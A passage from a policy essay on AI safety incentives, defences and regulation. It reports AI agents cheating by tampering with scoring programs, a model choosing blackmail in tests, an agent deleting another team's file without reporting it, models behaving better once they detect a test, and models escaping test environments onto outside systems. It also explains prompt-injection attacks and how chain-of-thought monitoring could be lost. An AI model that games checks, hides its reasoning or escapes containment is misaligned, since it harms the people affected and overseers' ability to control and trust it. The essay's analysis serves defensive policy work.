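The last result is the most useful because the training looked unlike the test. In the training conversations, the model only advised a person who could, for example, reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and never had to act itself. This model also did best overall on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

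In a separate experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's statement also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour but not usefulness, so their results don't show how large the alignment tax is. It is probably small, since 3 million tokens is very little text for AI training. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers caution that other companies may get different results, and don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

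Their experiments also suggest that a company could look safer than it is by limiting its safety training to dilemmas like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

### Separating instructions from data

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and even a well-trained model may follow them. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, limits what those instructions can do even if the model follows them.

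Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the chat messages, and writes a short program to read the channel, find the address and send the message. A second, quarantined model reads the chat and picks out the address, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

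If a chat message contains an order to send the company's files to a stranger, the order has no effect because the program has no such step. The attacker could still post a false address for Bob, so CaMeL checks each action against a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending messages to an address from an untrusted source.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL and other defences on 15 open models, most of them small. CaMeL stopped almost every attack but solved well under half as many tasks as an undefended agent.

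| Defence | Tasks solved without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

A low attack success rate can be misleading if the agent completes few tasks. DRIFT let no attacks through on four of the models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack. None of these defences leaves an agent able to do the same job as an undefended one, so none fully counts as technically safer.

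Whether CaMeL is worth its cost depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. Suppose each completed task is worth $1 and attackers target one task in 1,000. By Xu and colleagues' figures, CaMeL reduces the value of completed work by about 35 cents per task and prevents about 165 successful attacks per million tasks. Before counting the cost of extra computing, CaMeL pays for itself only if a successful attack does more than about $2,100 of damage. If half the damage falls on people other than the agent's owner, a self-interested owner will want CaMeL only if the total damage exceeds about $4,200.

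Many tasks failed under CaMeL because the model couldn't write a working program. With one model, 68% of the programs failed to run. Stronger models should do better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL and found that more capable models tended to lose fewer tasks, with only modest losses for the strongest. If a strong model lost only 5 cents of work per task in the example above, CaMeL would pay for itself once an attack did about $300 of damage.

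CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed themselves, doesn't ask the model to write its own security rules. It lets an agent send money, for instance, only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. It used less computing than an agent with no defence. But if the amount of a bill appears only on the invoice, the agent can't pay it until the user confirms the amount.

### Who has adopted CaMeL

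A company can add CaMeL to an agent without waiting for anyone else. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it to businesses that can't retrain the models they use, because it adds protections around the model without changing it. CaMeLoT makes it more practical by checking the whole program before the agent acts. If the program would disconnect a computer without the required approval, the agent can revise it before wasting any work.

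Safer designs are harder to adopt when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one uses CaMeL. One agent may copy text from an untrusted database into its request to a second agent, which then treats the text as an instruction from its user. Their solution sends trusted instructions and untrusted data separately. Both agents have to support it, so a company that adopts it gains little until its partners do too.

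The best-known deployment uses only part of the idea behind CaMeL. Chrome, where Google's Gemini model can now operate websites for people, has a User Alignment Critic that Google says was partly inspired by CaMeL. The main model still reads web pages as it plans, so a malicious page can mislead it. The Critic then checks each proposed action against the user's request. According to Google Cloud, which promotes the feature to businesses, the Critic receives only a description of the action and can veto it.

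The Critic is harder to fool because it doesn't read the page, but it is still a model making a judgement, so it can't offer the guarantees of CaMeL's fixed rules. In exchange, Chrome's agent can change its plan in response to what it finds on a page, which many tasks require. Google owns the laboratory that helped invent CaMeL, so no patent or rival kept it from using that design, but it seems to have preferred a cheaper one with weaker protection.

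### Readable and hidden reasoning

A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token. To solve a hard problem, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as people do with long division (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). People can read these notes, called the model's chain of thought, and so can other AI models that watch for misbehaviour.

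In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several leading AI companies and research groups urged developers to preserve the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. They argued that a model often can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing some of it down. But this ability is fragile, because a model may learn to hide bad thoughts if developers penalise it for writing them. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and build new models.

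A model could instead feed its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words. This approach, which researchers call neuralese, could be more efficient because a token carries very little information. A model that chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities passes on at most about 17 bits per token. An internal state of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each could hold 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as many, though the model may not be able to use all of them.

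In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

The market rewards readable reasoning less than it rewards preference training. Customers notice if a model is faster or cleverer, but few will inspect its reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint hurts a developer more if its rivals don't join in, and everyone shares the benefit.

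Developers themselves benefit from readable reasoning because it helps them find faults in their models. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models, it similarly uses an automated monitor to check their reasoning and actions for cheating.

Another technique might restore some of the visibility that hidden reasoning would remove. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain some of the same information, but the training doesn't require every detail to be true.

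Anthropic used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Readable reasoning therefore already leaves out some of what a model believes. The researchers tried the technique on three Claude models, and it may work less well on a model built to reason without words.

### A public test of cheating

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of AI models. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The person who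 assigned the task got the space, while the other team bore the loss.

The first, second, fifth and sixth rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others from a news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
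| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. They also make the most capable public models, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which in November 2026 ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. So a model can cheat rarely and still be among the most capable. Customers don't necessarily have to pay more for a low cheating rate either, since OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, cheated almost as rarely as Astra. Models that anyone can download, including those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, were among those that cheated most.

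This evidence doesn't measure the alignment tax, because nobody knows how capable Astra would be if OpenAI had spent less effort on preventing cheating. The companies with the best models may also have more money and staff for safety. Google's general attitude to safety can't explain its results either, because they vary too much.

The rates may not match how models behave in normal use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that added a sentence to one task, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a model could still recognise that it is in a test.

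Results also depend on the choice of tasks. On a different set that peralice helped to run, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, while Gray Swan found no difference between them. UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large for most such problems to explain, but they might explain the one between 0.8% and 4.1%.

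### Whether buyers reward safety

Some people expect competition to favour alignment because businesses won't keep paying for an agent that lies about its work. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release better models has also pushed companies to build better tools for finding misbehaviour. One is Petri, an AI agent that tests other models in realistic scenarios and has a further model score their behaviour. Misbehaviour scores fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI, the maker of Grok.

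Rinehart relies on audit scores, not sales. The scores are good evidence that some companies made their models safer, but those companies may have done so because they worried about regulation or bad publicity, or cared about safety for its own sake. xAI faced the same competition and did not make the same progress. If customers punished cheating heavily, a model that cheats in half its runs should be hard to sell, unless it is very cheap or customers don't know.

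Many customers probably didn't know how safe the models were. Before Gray Swan's tracker, most public information about the safety of AI models came from the companies that made them, according to InternetUA.

The opposing view is that competition rewards only the kinds of safety that customers notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives some idea of what they notice. It collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which an AI model sorted by type. In 43% of them, the agent did more than the user wanted, and in 17% it destroyed something. Only 6% involved gaming a goal or a test, and 15 complaints (0.4%) were about hidden backdoors, which let an attacker into a system later.

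Backdoors may be rare, or users may rarely find them. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks went well for each one that went wrong. Still, a user who loses a folder notices at once and can switch to another model the same day. Customers are much less able to punish a developer for a backdoor they haven't found.

The adoption of safer designs fits this second view somewhat better. Preference training improved what customers saw and became standard. CaMeL prevents attacks that most users never encounter, but they would notice the tasks it fails to complete. Google chose a less strict design for Chrome. The comparison is weak evidence about buyers because CaMeL is also newer and, at least on small models, costs much more.

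Researchers could run a better test with Gray Swan's tracker by checking whether models with low cheating rates gained more customers after 1 December 2026 than other models of similar price and ability. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, a label with test results helped people choose better AI systems. But a buyer who went by cheating rates alone would pick GPT-6.2 Astra without learning whether anyone can still read its reasoning.

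## Voluntary pledges, formal standards and law for AI safety

A developer may win few customers by keeping its models' reasoning readable, but practices like this can still spread. Other developers may copy them or pledge to follow them, a standards body may write them into a formal safety standard, or a government may require them.

Railway managers chose a coupler years before the Safety Appliance Act made companies use one. With AI, companies are making pledges at the same time as committees draft standards and the EU starts to enforce its law.

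### How a law adopts a standard

Lawmakers rarely know how to test a plug or an AI model, so they often refer to a standard instead of writing the technical details. British law, for example, refers to BS 1363, the standard for plugs.

The EU usually works less directly. A law such as the AI Act sets a general requirement, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies to work out the details. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirement. A company can use another method, but then has to show that it meets the requirement. Most companies find it easier to follow the standard, so it becomes nearly compulsory in practice, although it is legally voluntary.

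If a law cites the 2026 edition of a standard, companies must follow that edition even after a 2028 edition corrects a mistake. If the law requires the current edition, corrections apply automatically, but an unelected committee can change what companies must do.

### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

Many leading AI companies made safety commitments in July 2023. A UK government paper from that period describes how a company could go further by assessing a model's risks, deciding in advance what level of risk is too high, committing to specific protections at each level, and being ready to pause if those protections aren't in place.

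OpenAI published its version, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, and OpenAI (2025) cited it as progress on pledges made at international summits. The April 2025 edition has two capability thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical" capability, it must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The company therefore sets the thresholds, measures the model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

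Law then began to shape the pledges. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers catastrophic risks as California defines them and "systemic" risks as the EU does. California's law requires large developers to publish such a framework. Companies still write most of their own promises, but California can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their frameworks.

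In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The frameworks had not prevented this. In August, OpenAI said its safety rules were out of date and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The rules it was replacing were about 16 months old.

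OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed in September. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. For AI training, the main claim might be that a model can't reach the internet. The evidence could include the design of the network barriers, the results of attempts to break through them and tests of the alarm. A reviewer can then challenge each step of the argument. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

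OpenAI had put some of this into practice by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes the main changes. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model, and another before its release. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

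OpenAI has accepted delays under these measures, which suggests that they are more than publicity. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when more time was needed to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI is the main source for this account. Outsiders may soon be able to report more, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

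### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House counts as SpaceX. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by each company's board. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them binding.

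The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
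| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The summer's incidents were failures of this kind, so the companies are at least addressing a real problem.

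But the accord leaves a lot to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors must be in place a month before the standards, and the accord sets no date for them to finish their work. The standards are also internal to each company, so there may be six different sets. If one company requires its systems to halt a runaway model within 35 seconds and another allows an hour, each can pass an audit against its own rules.

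The main reason to expect some effect from these promises is that they are public and easy to check. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has an auditor, though it will be much harder to find out how good the auditor is. One of four California bills that OpenAI supports would set standards for AI auditors.

The accord also covers only its signatories, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) identified limited coverage and lack of enforcement as the two basic problems with voluntary safety codes. Limited coverage weakens a code because an attacker can use whichever model has the least protection.

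### NIST, ISO and the European standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research into agents' security and identity. The work concerns both compatibility and safety. For example, an agent that can prove whom it works for is easier to connect to other companies' systems and harder to impersonate. NIST can bring companies together and publish guidance, but it can't require anyone to follow that guidance.

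ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To comply, a company must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, decide what to do about them, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does. OpenAI says the standard informed its governance framework.

The European standards are supposed to supply the detail behind the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission requested them in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. They released a draft on quality management for comment in October 2025 and aimed to finish the main standards around the end of 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules because the standards were late. Under that proposal, the rules would apply no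 later than December 2027 to stand-alone systems and August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices.

Unfinished standards were therefore holding up the law, which is a risk of adopting standards by reference. A company that expects compliance to be expensive has little reason to hurry the standards committee.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, did not have to wait for a formal standard in the same way. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for these models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer can use the code to show that it meets its obligations until a formal standard exists. Meta refused to sign it but is still subject to the law.

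### Who writes the standards, and what they require

National standards bodies send experts to the international and European committees. Large companies can pay for experts' time more easily than charities or the people an AI system might harm. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, looked at 143 members of the European committee on AI in 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Companies also have much of the expertise, so these shares alone don't show that the standards are biased.

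Companies can sway a safety standard by recruiting people to vote on it, as an American court case shows. Many states and cities write the National Electrical Code into law. In 1980, the private association that publishes the code voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, so like Edison's company, they had a safety argument as well as a commercial motive. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law for packing the meeting.

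What a standard requires may matter as much as who wrote it. The Safety Appliance Act required a clear outcome, that couplers lock on impact. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly requires procedures, so a company whose agents cheat in 1% of tasks and one whose agents cheat in 50% could both be certified if each had assessed the risk and followed its own plan for dealing with it.

Procedures are still useful because a company that has to look for a risk may find it, and a written record makes a cover-up harder. They are also easier to agree on when nobody knows how to measure the outcome. But some AI outcomes can already be measured. A standard could require developers to be able to stop a model within a set number of seconds, or to show that attempts to escape a test environment fail. Cheating rates would be harder to use in a standard because models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test.

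In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called in September for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. These may have to come before rules about outcomes, because such rules depend on measuring the outcomes well.

### What the European Commission can now do

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale in the EU and order the developer to reduce risks. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

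These powers are facing their first test as the Commission's AI Office seeks information about the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The change to formal requests matters because a developer can be fined solely for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to one.

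Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this in October as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that it may open them in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

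The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt this. If those lawyers are right, a developer has clear duties for a model it sells and far fewer for a more capable one it is still testing. The hacked organisations had bought nothing from the developers, so this gap would leave an external harm largely outside the Act.

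Other laws may fill part of the gap. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's agents escaped test environments, and has asked a court to order safeguards. An order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers who expect similar lawsuits would have a reason to add safeguards before they are sued, just as American shops had a reason to replace old equipment once card networks made them liable for fraud on it.

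### Why competitors hesitate to agree

Developers could also agree among themselves to be more careful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone falls behind its competitors. The same happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

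But an agreement between competitors to hold back can break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

If four developers share descriptions of attacks on their models, customers lose little or nothing, so a court would probably not object. If the four agree not to release any model that fails a common safety test, customers may have to wait longer for some products, and the developers would need to justify the test. If they agree to halve the speed of their research whatever the tests show, they are much closer to a cartel that limits production. The agreements that would slow a dangerous race the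 most are therefore the riskiest legally.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will need to show more than similar public statements to win, because companies can reach the same view independently. But even a weak case costs money to defend and may lead lawyers to advise against meetings.

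The companies disagree about how much protection from antitrust law they need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' views on this in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses and chose whom to ask, so their answers may not be representative of the field.

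In 2014, according to Brookings, the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, since this is very different from sharing prices or business plans. Similar guidance could cover test results and reports of AI incidents. But it would not bind courts, and private citizens could still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did. An exemption would offer more protection, but companies could use it to hide an agreement that had little to do with safety. Table saw makers were accused of boycotting a safety brake, which they denied, and a broad exemption for "safety talks" might have made that claim harder to bring.

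A supervised standard avoids some of this problem. Brookings points to the electricity industry, where an industry organisation writes rules to prevent blackouts and a federal regulator supervises it. Companies then slow down or spend money because a public body has approved the rule rather than because they made a private deal.

### Whether standards speed up safety or freeze it

The best argument for formal standards is that they let careful companies stop worrying about being undercut. They also save work, because a developer that faces different tests in California, Brussels and London may spend its safety staff's time on paperwork that one shared test could replace. Written standards are useful in court too. Brookings notes that courts already use medical standards to decide whether a doctor is liable, and a similar standard for AI would give an injured person a benchmark for the developer's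 conduct.

However, the methods may be too immature to write into a standard. A committee that met in early 2026 might have decided that an isolated computing environment was enough to contain a model during testing, but by July OpenAI had learned that it was not. OpenAI's latest proposal has the same problem. Its first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies neither the threshold nor how to pass.

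The harm an early standard does depends on how it is written. Suppose today's best test catches 60% of dangerous faults and improves by 10 percentage points a year. Without a standard, 80% of developers always use the latest test and the rest use none. With a fixed standard, everyone must use today's test and nothing else. With a minimum standard, everyone must use at least today's test, and the same 80% keep using the latest one.

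| Share of dangerous faults caught | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 48% | 56% | 64% |
| Fixed standard | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Minimum standard | 60% | 68% | 76% |

The fixed standard helps at first but is worse than no standard by the second year. If only half of developers would test voluntarily, the fixed standard would stay ahead throughout, because even a perfect voluntary test would catch only 50% of faults. The minimum standard does best, but only if careful developers don't relax to the minimum. They might, and in Laufer and colleagues' model a weak minimum can even reduce safety. So an early standard seems most useful where many companies are doing nothing, and where it sets a minimum that a committee regularly raises.

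The other objection is that compliance costs weigh more on small companies. If complying with a standard costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.025% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 10%. Incumbents may therefore welcome rules that keep competitors out. OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements might reflect this motive, a sincere concern about safety, or both.

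Lawmakers can limit the problem by applying the strictest rules only to the most powerful models. The AI Act does this by presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training on that scale costs many millions of dollars, so few small companies do it. Rules for auditors or for every company that uses AI would be harder on small firms. Lawmakers have to revise a threshold based on computing power as training becomes more efficient, or dangerous models will eventually fall below it.
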